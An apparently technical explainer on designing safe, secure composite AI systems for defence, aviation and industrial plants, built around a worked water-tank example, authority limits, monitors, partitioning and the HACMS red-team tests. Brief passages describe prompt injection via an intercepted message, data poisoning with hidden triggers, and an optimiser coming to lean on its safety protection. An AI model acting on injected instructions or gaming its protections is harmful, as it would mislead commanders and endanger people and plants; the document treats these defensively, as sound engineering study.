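# Architecture for secure, resilient and trustworthy composite AI systems in defence, aerospace and critical infrastructure

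## What composite AI systems are and how they fail

A composite AI system combines learned models with conventional software, physical models, sensors and people. The learned models, also called learned components, are parts whose behaviour engineers fitted to data, such as a neural network that finds vehicles in camera images or a language model that summarises reports. Much of the rest is conventional software, such as a deterministic controller, which gives the same output for the same input and internal state. Engineers can therefore work out in advance what the controller will do. They can rarely do that for a learned component, and many of the architectural problems in defence, aerospace and critical infrastructure arise from this difference.

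Authors use several names for such systems. In *Graph-Based Orchestration of Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026), a "composite AI system" contains both models that learn from data and purely algorithmic models. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses "compound AI" for AI models and engineered software under explicit control logic. Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* uses a narrower term, "hybrid AI", for machine learning combined with explicit rules and logic. Many composite systems are also cyber-physical systems, meaning their software senses and acts on the physical world.

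Composite AI systems vary widely in how much of the work AI does. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, describe a continuum from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything", and they expect assurance to get harder as AI does more.

### Three examples

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* describes the two layers of software that each aircraft carries. "Flight autonomy" is the safety-critical software that keeps the aircraft in the air. "Mission autonomy" is the AI pilot, which works out how to carry out a human operator's directions. A government-owned standard fixes the interface between the layers, so one AI pilot can replace another. On one test flight, Anduril's YFQ-44A switched from Shield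 AI's Hivemind software to Anduril's own without landing. The Air Force now buys the two layers separately and has six vendors in its mission autonomy pool, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Hivemind had flown several of the aircraft in formation and through beyond-visual-range combat tactics.

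A plant optimiser is a learned component that chooses settings for an industrial process, for instance to run pumps when electricity is cheap. The worked example is a small one. A storage tank has vertical walls and a liquid surface of 100 square metres, and it overflows when the level reaches 5.0 m. An AI optimiser sets the inflow. The most it can cause is a net inflow (inflow minus outflow) of 0.5 cubic metres a second, so the level can rise by at most

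0.5 m³/s ÷ 100 m² = 0.005 m/s,

or 5 millimetres every second. Pumps, an inlet valve, a level sensor, conventional control software and an operator make up the rest of the system.

In a command-support tool, a language model reads incoming reports and drafts a summary, conventional software keeps the map and the unit positions, a route planner computes options, and a commander chooses among them. The tool doesn't act on anything physical, but a wrong summary can send people to the wrong place. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) reports that command-and-control software is the largest software segment in European defence. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) notes that humans still make most decisions in current military operations, with exceptions such as the Iron Dome air defence system.

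### Safety, security and resilience

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whatever the cause. Security is protection against people who mean to misuse, alter or disable the system. Resilience is the ability to keep essential functions going through a disturbance and to recover afterwards. Sofia and colleagues connect resilience with graceful degradation, in which a system under stress keeps running with reduced performance.

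AI makes safety and security harder to separate. According to Thales, this is because a change in a model's inputs that leads to a wrong output may come from an attacker or from ordinary weather. For example, a tank can overflow because its level sensor has frozen or because an intruder has falsified the sensor's reading. The two causes need different remedies because an attacker, unlike ice, adapts to the defence.

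Designers also have to decide what the system should do after a failure. A fail-safe system stops in a safe state, while a fail-operational system keeps working, perhaps at a reduced level. If overflow is the only hazard, the tank can be fail-safe, since closing the inlet valve ends the danger. If the tank also feeds a cooling circuit, closing the valve can create a new hazard by letting the tank run empty. An aircraft cannot stop safely in flight, so the functions that keep it airborne must be fail-operational. Safe stops also create a security risk, because anyone who can trigger one can shut down the plant.

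### The main kinds of failure

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model meets in use and those in its training data. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists three causes: training data that cover part of the intended conditions poorly, simulations that differ from reality, and a change in how often rare cases occur. The last is easy to overlook because it can happen without anything unfamiliar appearing. Learning methods tend to give up accuracy on rare cases to gain accuracy on common ones, so an optimiser trained mostly on dry weather may do badly in a wet year even if its data included storms. These problems are worse in defence. The European Defence Agency points out that military data are scarce and that a move to a new environment can make an existing training set obsolete.

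Manipulated sensor input is a false or altered signal that an attacker uses to mislead a component. Examples include a forged reading from a level sensor and a few stickers on a real object that defeat a vision model. The National Academies reported that by 2025 researchers had not raised accuracy under attack much above 70 per cent on RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to such manipulation. The European Defence Agency expects deception to continue indefinitely but treats it as a remote concern while military AI still lacks basic abilities, such as driving cross-country without GPS. That ordering may suit a research programme, but it suits a fielded system less well because an adversary can study the system.

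Data poisoning attacks a model during training. An attacker who can add or alter training examples may introduce a fault that appears only under conditions the attacker chooses, so ordinary tests may never trigger it.

Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. In the command-support tool, an intercepted message might contain an instruction to leave a certain unit out of the summary. Because the model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, the defences belong largely to the architecture around it.

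A compromised neighbouring component is a part under an attacker's control that other parts still trust. It can send false data that is well-formed and plausible, or use permissions it was given for another purpose. For example, an optimiser may work correctly but receive false data from a compromised historical database.

Some faults arise only from the combination of parts, each of which would pass its own tests. Suppose a technician replaces the tank's level sensor with one that measures the distance from the rim down to the liquid. With the tank at 4.0 m, the new sensor correctly reports 1.0 m. The optimiser treats the tank as nearly empty and starts filling it. As the level rises, the reading falls, so the optimiser keeps filling.

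Such incidents are common in office software. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) analysed 150 incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components. In 51 per cent of them, the system kept producing wrong output that passed every health check. These silent failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, against 12 minutes for crashes. In one incident, a company's search tool found documents by comparing numerical codes that represented their meaning with codes for users' questions. A scheduled job began to produce the document codes with a different model, while the question codes still came from the old one. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The language model kept writing fluent answers from irrelevant documents, and nine days passed before a user complained.

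These figures do not apply directly to a plant or an aircraft, because most of the incidents came from open-source projects and the rest from a small number of organisations. The sample also includes only systems with several AI components, so it cannot be used to compare how often faults occur between parts and inside a single model. It does show how faults between parts occur, and that monitors on each part may detect nothing wrong when they do.

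### Why a good test score does not make a safe system

A test score is usually an average over a set of examples, so it doesn't show when errors occur or how the other parts of the system respond to them. Safety depends on both. Suppose the tank's optimiser issues one command a second and 99.9 per cent of its commands are right. A day has 86,400 seconds, so it issues about 86 wrong commands a day. Suppose also that each wrong command causes one second of maximum net inflow when the level should hold steady. If the errors are scattered through the day, each raises the level by 5 millimetres, and the optimiser has plenty of time to draw off the excess. With the same score, 86 consecutive errors would raise the level by 0.43 m, causing a tank filled to 4.6 m to overflow.

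Unbroken runs of errors are also to be expected, because a stuck sensor or an unfamiliar storm lasts many seconds and the model is likely to make the same mistake every second.

Even a perfect score on the test data would leave the boundaries between parts untested. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, follow information from the sensors through perception and planning to physical action, and argue that uncertainty, meaning and assumptions can get lost at each step. A vision model may be 60 per cent sure that it sees a truck, but if only the word "truck" reaches the planner, the planner will operate as if the truck were certainly there. Delays cause a similar problem. A level reading that arrives ten seconds late can be 0.05 m too low by the time the optimiser uses it, and testing the optimiser on stored data will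 reveal this error only if the test includes the delay.

Tests may also fail to reflect the conditions a system will meet in use. The National Academies conclude that the validity of learned components depends on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment, above all that the training data vary in every way that will matter later. More testing helps, but it relies on the same people's expectations of what might happen.

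Model quality still matters, because a better optimiser needs less protection from the rest of the system. Experts disagree about how far the safety argument can rely on the model. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the alignment of opaque models intractable and want engineers to treat AI components as untrusted black boxes, with checks from outside. The National Academies also want the components redesigned to maintain a verified level of accuracy throughout their intended conditions. An outside check looks sufficient for the tank, because a sensor can measure the hazard as a single number. Where no such number exists, safety has to depend more on the quality of the model.

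### Dividing authority

Most architectural patterns for these systems divide authority in the same way. A learned component proposes an action, an independent part checks it, and a trusted fallback controller can take over. The independent part is often a monitor, which compares inputs, outputs or the state of the system with stated conditions. Runtime assurance means checking an untrusted component during operation and intervening before it breaks a safety limit. One form of it is the Simplex architecture, which switches between an untrusted and a trusted controller. *GURU* (2026) finds the same arrangement across civil-aviation guidance and spacecraft research, with an independently designed monitor, hard limits on the learned component, and a human supervisor.

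The safety argument then rests on the check and the fallback, which can be small enough to analyse, rather than on understanding the model. But those two parts must themselves be shown to be reliable. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, the General Atomics aircraft in the same Air Force programme, crashed shortly after take-off. *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (General Atomics, 2026) reports that the review traced the loss to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), the company's president said this new autopilot had flown only about 43 times, while the company's standard one had flown close to 700,000 sorties. Neither account attributes the crash to the mission software. The fault was in the layer meant to protect the aircraft, and limiting the AI's authority does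 not protect against such a fault.

The guard must also be independent of the component it checks. If the optimiser and its monitor read the same level sensor, one stuck sensor defeats both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Perception is harder to guard, because often only another learned model can judge whether an image contains a pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby accept AI in the guard in such cases, provided that it differs from the component it guards. In the command-support tool, a person does most of the checking and may trust the system too much or too little. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough; the person needs training, alerts and a workable means of override.

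In the tank, the optimiser proposes an inflow, a monitor with its own level sensor compares the level with a limit, and a simple deterministic controller can close the inlet valve. The monitor, the switch and the valve must finish their work before the tank overflows. At the maximum rate of rise, a tank at level *h* overflows after (5.0 − *h*) ÷ 0.005 seconds, which leaves 200 seconds from 4.0 m and 20 seconds from 4.9 m.

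## Deciding what the AI may control

Designers have to decide how much authority the optimiser gets before they design a monitor or a fallback controller, because how high it may fill the tank determines how much time the tank's protection has to act. They can decide this in four steps: ask whether the job needs AI at all, list the control actions the AI could take, find how each could cause harm, and grant the least authority that still gives the benefit.

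### Finding the least authority

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, advises plant owners to check first whether an established technology already meets their need. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. In the paper's fictional example of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, the owner sets targets before choosing the technology: 25 per cent less downtime, 15 per cent lower maintenance costs, and few false alarms. The owner can then judge a simpler method against the same targets. Suppose a fixed pumping timetable would cut the tank's electricity bill by 9 per cent and the optimiser would cut it by 11 per cent. The extra saving of 2 percentage points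 would then have to justify using AI.

Sometimes the AI can do its work before the system runs. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* cites the newest standards for aircraft collision avoidance, whose developers used machine learning to build the risk models. Similarly, a model could produce next week's pumping schedule for an engineer to check and a conventional controller to run.

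The list of control actions should cover everything the AI's connections and permissions allow, which is often more than its designers intend. The tank optimiser only needs to influence the inflow, but if its account on the control system can also change alarm limits or stop pumps, those actions belong on the list until someone removes the permissions.

To find how an action could cause harm, engineers can go through a set of guidewords. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, describe one such set for software. Here it is applied to the command "set the inflow":

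| Guideword | What could happen at the tank |
|---|---|
| Omission | No new command arrives, and the valve stays open at its last setting |
| Commission | The optimiser starts filling while a technician is inside the tank |
| Early | Inflow rises before the downstream outlet has opened |
| Late | Inflow falls 40 seconds too late, and the level ends up to 0.2 m too high |
| Value | The optimiser commands maximum inflow with the tank nearly full |

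Fenn and colleagues expect that AI may need further guidewords. One candidate would cover commands that are each acceptable but together cause harm, such as opening and closing the valve hundreds of times a day until it jams.

The last step is to compare these harms with the control the AI needs to provide its benefit. If electricity prices change every half hour, the optimiser can achieve nearly all of its savings by choosing a target level every half hour, so it does not need to move the valve.

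### A ladder of authority

The possible grants form a ladder. A set-point is the target value that a controller works to hold, here a water level.

| Authority | In the tank | What can stop a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | The optimiser recommends a level and an operator enters it | The operator, the controller's limits, then the protection |
| Choose set-points within fixed bounds | It picks a level between 1.5 and 4.0 m, and a deterministic controller moves the valve | The controller's limits, then the protection |
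| Control directly | It sets the valve position every second | The protection |
| Perform a safety function | It decides when to close the inlet to prevent an overflow | Nothing, unless the tank has another layer of protection |

The largest step is from letting the AI choose set-points to letting it control equipment directly, because there is then no conventional controller between the AI and the valve. Bounds on the set-points work only if that controller enforces them, because a limit inside the optimiser or an instruction in a language model's prompt can fail together with the model.

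Faults in a safety function can stay hidden for much longer than faults in the other functions. A bad set-point usually shows up in the level within minutes, but an AI that would fail to close the inlet in an emergency can appear to work normally for years.

Advice carries risk too, because an operator who accepts every recommendation in effect lets the AI control the set-point. Under EASA's approach, a tool may need no formal qualification if people independently verify all its output, but it does need qualification if they rely on unverified output in safety-related work. EASA also classifies AI on a scale from Level 0, where it only gathers and analyses information, through assistance (Level 1) and cooperation (Level 2) to advanced automation (Level 3). A designer needs both this scale, which measures how closely people supervise the AI, and the ladder above, which measures how directly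 the AI can affect the process, because a closely supervised system may still control a valve directly.

### The CISA guidance for industrial plants

CISA and its partners sort AI uses by the Purdue model, a common way of dividing a plant's equipment and networks into levels.

| Purdue level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models |
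| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems for one process | Detecting early signs of equipment faults and alerting operators |
| 3 | Site-wide systems and data archives | Predicting maintenance needs, recommending actions to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for business processes, analysis of plant and office data |

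The table lists established and potential uses, so a listed use is not necessarily permitted. CISA generally places predictive models at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

The agencies are firmer on safety, writing that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They reason that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone and can produce plausible but false information. More capable models weaken both reasons, but a safety case also needs a defensible figure for how often the model fails, and greater capability does not provide one.

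For other kinds of control, CISA advises owners to limit, rather than prohibit, AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. Where AI does change control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state to trigger human involvement. They also want operators to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, which assumes that operators have kept the necessary skills.

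A human in the loop works best on the lower half of the ladder, because an operator can review a new set-point every half hour but not a valve command every second. CISA also warns that problems with active AI can escalate before operators notice them.

### What aviation and nuclear regulators accept

US airworthiness regulations require a manufacturer to show that equipment performs its intended function and creates no unacceptable hazard, whatever technology it contains. The FAA expects these rules to be adequate for "learned AI", meaning a model that stays fixed in service. It treats models that keep learning in operation as a research topic and says they may need new regulations.

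Showing compliance is harder because existing guidance calls for engineers to trace software back to requirements, and nobody can do this for the thousands of weights in a neural network. The FAA therefore considers its current software and hardware guidance inadequate for learned AI. It proposes to start with functions whose failure would have only minor effects and move to more critical ones as experience grows.

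In the EU, the AI Act is binding law and applies to aviation through an amendment to the basic aviation regulation. In response, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for AI that assists people or cooperates with them, and a second proposal will adapt these to individual parts of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to public comments on the first proposal. EASA (2026) has also released a draft concept paper on advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent.

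Industry is writing a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to fill the gap in methods, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists it as still in development. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) presented a draft that covers only models trained on labelled examples and then fixed, and that excludes the two most demanding levels of criticality. In research, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) examines AI at the highest level, but it carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

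The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission starts from the role a model plays. According to *GURU*, the Commission expects physics-based models to fill safety-significant roles in its 2024 gap assessment, and anticipates autonomous operation in the rule it proposed for microreactors in 2026. These positions are compatible because conventional software can run a reactor autonomously. Aviation has a clearer path than the nuclear industry for moving learned components into critical functions, though neither has finished it.

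*GURU*'s abstract says that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires" the paper's own division of authority between learned and validated parts. This is an overstatement, because most of the documents it cites are proposals, roadmaps or research. Airworthiness regulations, the AI Act and the conditions of a nuclear licence are binding. EASA's proposal and the microreactor rule will become binding only if the authorities adopt them. The FAA roadmap, EASA's concept papers and the CISA guidance are advisory, and CISA states that all action under its guidance is voluntary.

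Technical standards fall between advice and obligation. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), which explains how to apply a widely used standard for aircraft development, describes its contents as recommendations. But regulators often accept such standards as a way to show compliance, and a manufacturer that departs from one must persuade them another way. A contract can also make recommendations binding.

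### Integrity and assurance levels

Industrial plants rate protection functions by safety integrity level (SIL). The international standard IEC 61508 and its counterpart for process plants, IEC 61511, define four levels by how rarely the function fails. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, SIL 1 means it fails fewer than one in ten times it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 means fewer than one in 10,000.

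Civil aviation uses design assurance levels (DALs), which run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. A DAL determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check an item. Separate targets limit the item's hourly failure rate.

Both schemes place the strictest demands on the parts that the safety argument relies on, so designers can base that argument on a simple part instead of a complicated one. In conventional aviation software, Fenn and colleagues explain, if the overall function needs DAL A, the monitor and the backup can meet DAL A while the complex function meets only DAL C. This saves effort because a simple monitor is much easier to verify than the function it checks. In the tank, engineers would need to prove a level switch and a shut-off valve instead of a neural network.

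Assessors will not always accept the shift. Even with a DAL A monitor and backup, current aviation practice requires at least DAL C for the AI, so the AI cannot be the wholly untrusted black box that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. The monitor must also detect every failure condition of the AI under all operating conditions, and no failure of the AI may disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think separation can keep AI failures from disabling the monitor, but they are unsure whether AI can meet the other two requirements. Detecting every failure is realistic for the tank's level but not for perception.

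Designers may also lower the AI's assurance level only once, so they cannot lower it for a monitor if they have already done so because the aircraft has another independent means of doing the same job. If the monitor reads data that the AI's software has processed, that software needs the same level of assurance as the monitor.

An assessor will also ask what happens after the monitor rejects the AI's output. A monitor alone blocks a wrong output but supplies nothing in its place, which is enough for the tank if overflow is the only hazard. Where the function must continue, the backup has to perform it well enough, however often and for however long the AI is unavailable.

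### The tank's risk budget

Suppose the unrestricted optimiser makes a dangerous request, one that would overflow the tank if nothing intervened, once in every 100 hours. That is about 88 requests a year. Suppose also that the owner will tolerate 0.0001 overflows a year, or one in 10,000 years. The protection may then fail with a probability of

0.0001 ÷ 88 ≈ 0.0000011,

or about once per million requests. Even SIL 4 covers failure probabilities only down to one in 100,000, and IEC 61511 tells designers to avoid needing SIL 4 where they reasonably can.

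Now let the conventional controller reject any set-point above 4.0 m and move the valve itself. A bad choice by the optimiser becomes dangerous only when the controller also fails. If that cuts dangerous requests to 0.1 a year, the protection may fail with a probability of

0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001,

or once per thousand requests. This is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, which ordinary industrial equipment can reach. The bounds have made the protection's task 880 times easier without any improvement to the model.

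The numbers in the second calculation are also more reliable. Fenn and colleagues report that there is no broadly accepted method for determining the failure rates of learned components, so the figure of 88 is little more than a guess, and an unusually wet year could double it. The 0.1 depends mainly on the controller. Under IEC 61511, designers may not assume fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour for an ordinary control system, which is about 0.09 a year. An assessor is therefore unlikely to accept a figure much lower than 0.1.

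### When the AI relies on the protection

Designers choose protection based on how often they expect it to be used, and an AI can change that frequency. Suppose the tank's shut-off valve jams once in 50 years on average, and technicians test it every five weeks. A jam goes unnoticed for about two and a half weeks on average, so the valve is not working for about one-thousandth of the time. With an average of one dangerous request every 10 years, the tank meets its target of one overflow in 10,000 years.

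With 88 requests a year, the next one arrives about four days after a jam, usually before the next test. Nearly every jam now causes an overflow, and the tank overflows about once in 55 years. More frequent testing helps less because requests already come more often than tests. The overflow rate now depends mainly on how often the valve jams, which may increase as the extra use wears it out. The standards therefore rate a protection function that acts more than once a year by its dangerous failures per hour instead of its failures per request.

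An optimiser can come to rely on the protection without anyone intending it. If its training simulator includes a shut-off valve that always works, filling the tank to the brim carries no penalty, and training may favour it. Designers can count every activation of the protection as a failure in training and keep counting activations in service. If the true rate were 0.1 activations a year, the chance of two in the same year would be only about 1 in 200, so a second activation within a year is good reason to withdraw the optimiser's authority and review the budget.

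### The Boeing 737 MAX

The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX relied on the crew as the safeguard. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional software, not AI. It pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

Boeing first let MCAS move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing, it raised this limit to 2.5 degrees so that the system would also work at low speed. MCAS could activate again after the pilots had countered it, so repeated activations could move the stabiliser by more than 2.5 degrees in total.

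Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation of MCAS and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the simulator tests behind this assumption had left out the other cockpit warnings that a faulty sensor would set off. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, a false sensor reading led MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, brought the total number of deaths to 346.

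Boeing's redesign reduced MCAS's authority and its dependence on one sensor. The system now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can no longer move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the control column.

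## Separating AI software from control software

The limits on the tank's set-point made the protection system's task 880 times easier, but only because the conventional controller enforces them. If the optimiser runs on the same computer as that controller, a fault in the optimiser could overwrite the 4.0 m limit, use up the processor time the controller needs or crash the machine. An attacker who has taken over the optimiser could do the same on purpose. Engineers therefore separate the two programs so that the optimiser can affect the controller only by sending it commands. The interface between them is a trust boundary, where data or commands passing between parts trusted to different degrees must be checked.

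### From separate processes to separate computers

The table lists the main ways to separate software, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Separation | What it blocks | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Processes under one operating system | One program overwriting another's memory | Faults in the operating system and its drivers, competition for processor time |
| Virtual machines under a hypervisor | The takeover of one operating system spreading to the next | Faults in the hypervisor and its simulated devices, competition for processor time |
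| Time and memory partitions (ARINC 653) | A program exceeding its share of time or memory | Slowdowns caused by other processor cores, faults in the partitioning software |
| Partitions on a verified kernel (seL4) | Attacks through bugs in the kernel | Timing effects, hardware flaws, configuration mistakes |
| Separate computers | Competition for processor and memory | Bad commands, floods of messages, shared power supplies and maintenance tools |

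An operating system such as Linux gives each running program, or process, its own memory, and the processor's hardware stops other processes from accessing it, so an ordinary crash in one process doesn't corrupt the others. But every process depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has full control of the machine. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, many of them in drivers, the programs that operate devices. Most drivers run inside the kernel, so one exploitable bug in a camera driver can let an attacker take over the control software too.

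A hypervisor lets one computer run several operating systems, each in its own virtual machine. An attacker who takes over the optimiser's copy of Linux still has to break the hypervisor, which can be much smaller than Linux. The devices that a hypervisor simulates are a common weak point. In 2015 a security researcher disclosed VENOM, a bug in the simulated floppy-disk drive of QEMU, a program that many hypervisors use. The bug could let software break out of its virtual machine, even on computers where nobody used the drive.

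ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems, adds control over timing. Each partition, a protected share of the computer's memory and processing time, gets fixed windows in a repeating schedule. Suppose the tank's computer repeats its schedule every 100 milliseconds. The controller needs only 5 milliseconds but gets 20, and the optimiser gets the other 80. If the optimiser gets stuck in an endless loop, the operating system interrupts it at the end of its window and the controller runs on time.

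This guarantee weakens on a processor with several cores, because programs running at the same time on different cores share the path to memory. In 2019 Michael Bechtel and Heechul Yun slowed a program more than 300-fold by running attack programs on the other cores of a small embedded computer. Giving each core its own part of the shared cache, a store of recently used data, did not help, because the attack filled the cache's internal queues, which made every core wait.

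At that rate, the tank controller's 5 milliseconds of work would take 1.5 seconds of processor time. With 20 milliseconds available in every 100, it would finish after 7.5 seconds, during which the level could rise by almost 4 centimetres. The tank can tolerate that delay, but an autopilot that has to correct an aircraft's attitude many times a second cannot. The system can pause the other cores while the critical program runs, or give each core a budget of memory accesses and pause it when it reaches the limit, but both remedies take computing time away from the AI.

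Graphics processors, which run many learned components, are harder to divide. Their drivers are large, and a long calculation can keep other work waiting. In 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits showed that one program could read data another left behind on several makers' graphics processors, including a language model's answers. A graphics processor can also write directly to main memory, bypassing the protection between processes, unless separate hardware called an IOMMU restricts where it can write. The safest arrangement is to keep the control software off the graphics processor, place the driver in the AI's partition and use the IOMMU to confine the device to that partition's memory.

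### What a verified kernel guarantees

All the partitions on a computer depend on the kernel that enforces them. The seL4 kernel has roughly 10,000 lines of code, few enough for its designers to prove mathematically that the code matches its specification. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) explains that the proof rules out classes of bugs that attackers commonly exploit, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The proof also guarantees integrity and confidentiality, meaning that one partition can't alter or read another's data without permission.

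Designers still have to set the permissions correctly, because seL4 will let the optimiser move the valve if an engineer gives its partition access. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as documented, and they do not rule out a partition learning something about its neighbours from how long its own operations take. The original proofs covered a single core, so they do not address the slowdown described above. A designer can combine a verified kernel, which is the better defence against an intruder, with a fixed schedule, which is the better defence against a program that overruns.

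Software is also hard to verify after it is written. Fisher and colleagues attribute part of the recent progress in verification to teams writing code and proof together instead of trying to verify existing code. A designer can run an old Linux system in a partition on seL4, but cannot expect anyone to verify Linux itself.

Running the AI on a separate computer avoids most of these problems, because the AI and the controller then share no processor or memory. A U.S. Air Force slide (2024) proposes this for older aircraft, with new functions on a "sidecar" computer beside the existing mission computer and the flight-critical processing. The computers are still linked, however, and a faulty one can flood the link with messages. To guard against this, the military data bus MIL-STD-1553 uses a hardware timer that cuts off any device that transmits continuously for more than 800 microseconds.

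The choice is easy for the tank, since a small industrial controller is cheap and the optimiser can have its own computer. On an aircraft, every extra computer adds weight and needs power and cooling, so designers have more reason to rely on partitions.

### The command interface

Separation leaves one intended route from the AI to the controller, and designers should keep that route narrow. The tank's optimiser needs to send only a target level every half hour. The controller, on its own side of the boundary, can check each message like this:

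| Check | Rule for the tank | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Type | One number, a level in metres, in a message of fixed length | Malformed messages and every other kind of command |
| Range | From 1.5 to 4.0 m | A request to overfill the tank |
| Rate | At most one change every 20 minutes, of no more than 0.5 m | Rapid changes that wear out the valve |
| Time stamp and sequence number | No more than 5 seconds old, and later than the last accepted message | Delayed or repeated messages |
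| Timeout | After 65 minutes without a valid message, return to 2.5 m | A crashed or disconnected optimiser |

Small mistakes in these checks can defeat them. Calculations such as zero divided by zero produce a special value called "not a number", and any test of whether it is greater or smaller than something is false. A controller written to reject levels below 1.5 m or above 4.0 m will therefore accept this value, while one written to accept only levels of at least 1.5 m and at most 4.0 m will reject it.

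Only valid messages should reset the timeout. Otherwise, a broken optimiser that keeps sending invalid messages would prevent the fallback from starting. The controller also needs its own clock, because an attacker who can set the clock can make old messages look new.

The right timeout depends on how much authority the AI has. Here the controller keeps the level within its bounds whether or not new commands arrive, so waiting 65 minutes loses only some savings. If the optimiser set the inflow directly every second, three missed messages would be a reasonable trigger, and the level could rise by at most 15 millimetres before the fallback took over. A shorter timeout would reduce that rise by a few millimetres but cause more false trips, in which the fallback takes over when there is no danger.

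The controller must also verify who sent each message. McClurg and Vriesenga's *An Architectural Perspective on Securing Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* argues that attackers move through a platform along trusted connections between its parts, and that most such connections in modern systems are unsecured. In one example, a rogue device on a vehicle's data bus answers faster than the real AI and operates the brakes. Authentication, in which each device proves its identity to the other, stops this attack. It does not stop an attacker who has taken over the real AI, because that AI's messages still pass authentication. The range and rate limits must therefore apply to authenticated messages too.

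Format checks cannot catch a bad command that looks reasonable. For example, a request for 3.9 m just before a storm passes every test in the table, and the tank then depends on its controller and overflow protection.

### The HACMS attack tests

The best-known adversarial test of this kind of separation comes from the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, began in 2012. *DARPA’s HACMS Program*, by the programme's founding manager, Kathleen Fisher, describes how researchers developed their tools on an open-source quadcopter before specialists applied them to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that only Boeing's engineers could access.

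Boeing's engineers believed the original helicopter was immune to cyber-attack. According to DARPA, a red team of ethical hackers quickly got into its computer system and from there easily reached the flight-control computer, which gave them control of everything.

For the redesign, the engineers moved the mission computer, which runs the camera and communicates with the ground, onto seL4. They put untrusted software, including the camera's, into separate virtual machines. Boeing's own staff did most of this work, which suggests that ordinary aerospace engineers can use a verified kernel without being able to write the proofs.

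The red team then had six weeks to attack the new version. An article on the Lifeboat Foundation website reports that the team had more access to the helicopter's network than real attackers could expect. They started inside the camera's virtual machine, as if an earlier attack had succeeded, and could not break out of it or disrupt the flight. In February 2017 the helicopter also came under attack in flight from rogue camera software and from a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the aircraft kept flying safely.

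This is strong evidence that partitions can contain an intruder, and it applies to AI because a designer can isolate a learned component as the engineers isolated the camera software. But the engineers changed the system's layout and improved its code at the same time, so we can't tell from the result how much the proofs added. A similar layout on an unverified kernel might also have lasted six weeks. A hostile state could spend years attacking the same target. Much of the aircraft's software remained unverified, and the red team found many vulnerabilities over the whole programme.

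A kernel can't prevent an enemy from jamming the radio or sending false satellite-navigation signals. It also doesn't protect against flaws in the processor, such as the Spectre vulnerabilities published in 2018, which let one program infer another's secrets. The helicopter had no AI pilot, so nobody tested whether its flight software would withstand well-formed but harmful commands from a component that was supposed to direct it.

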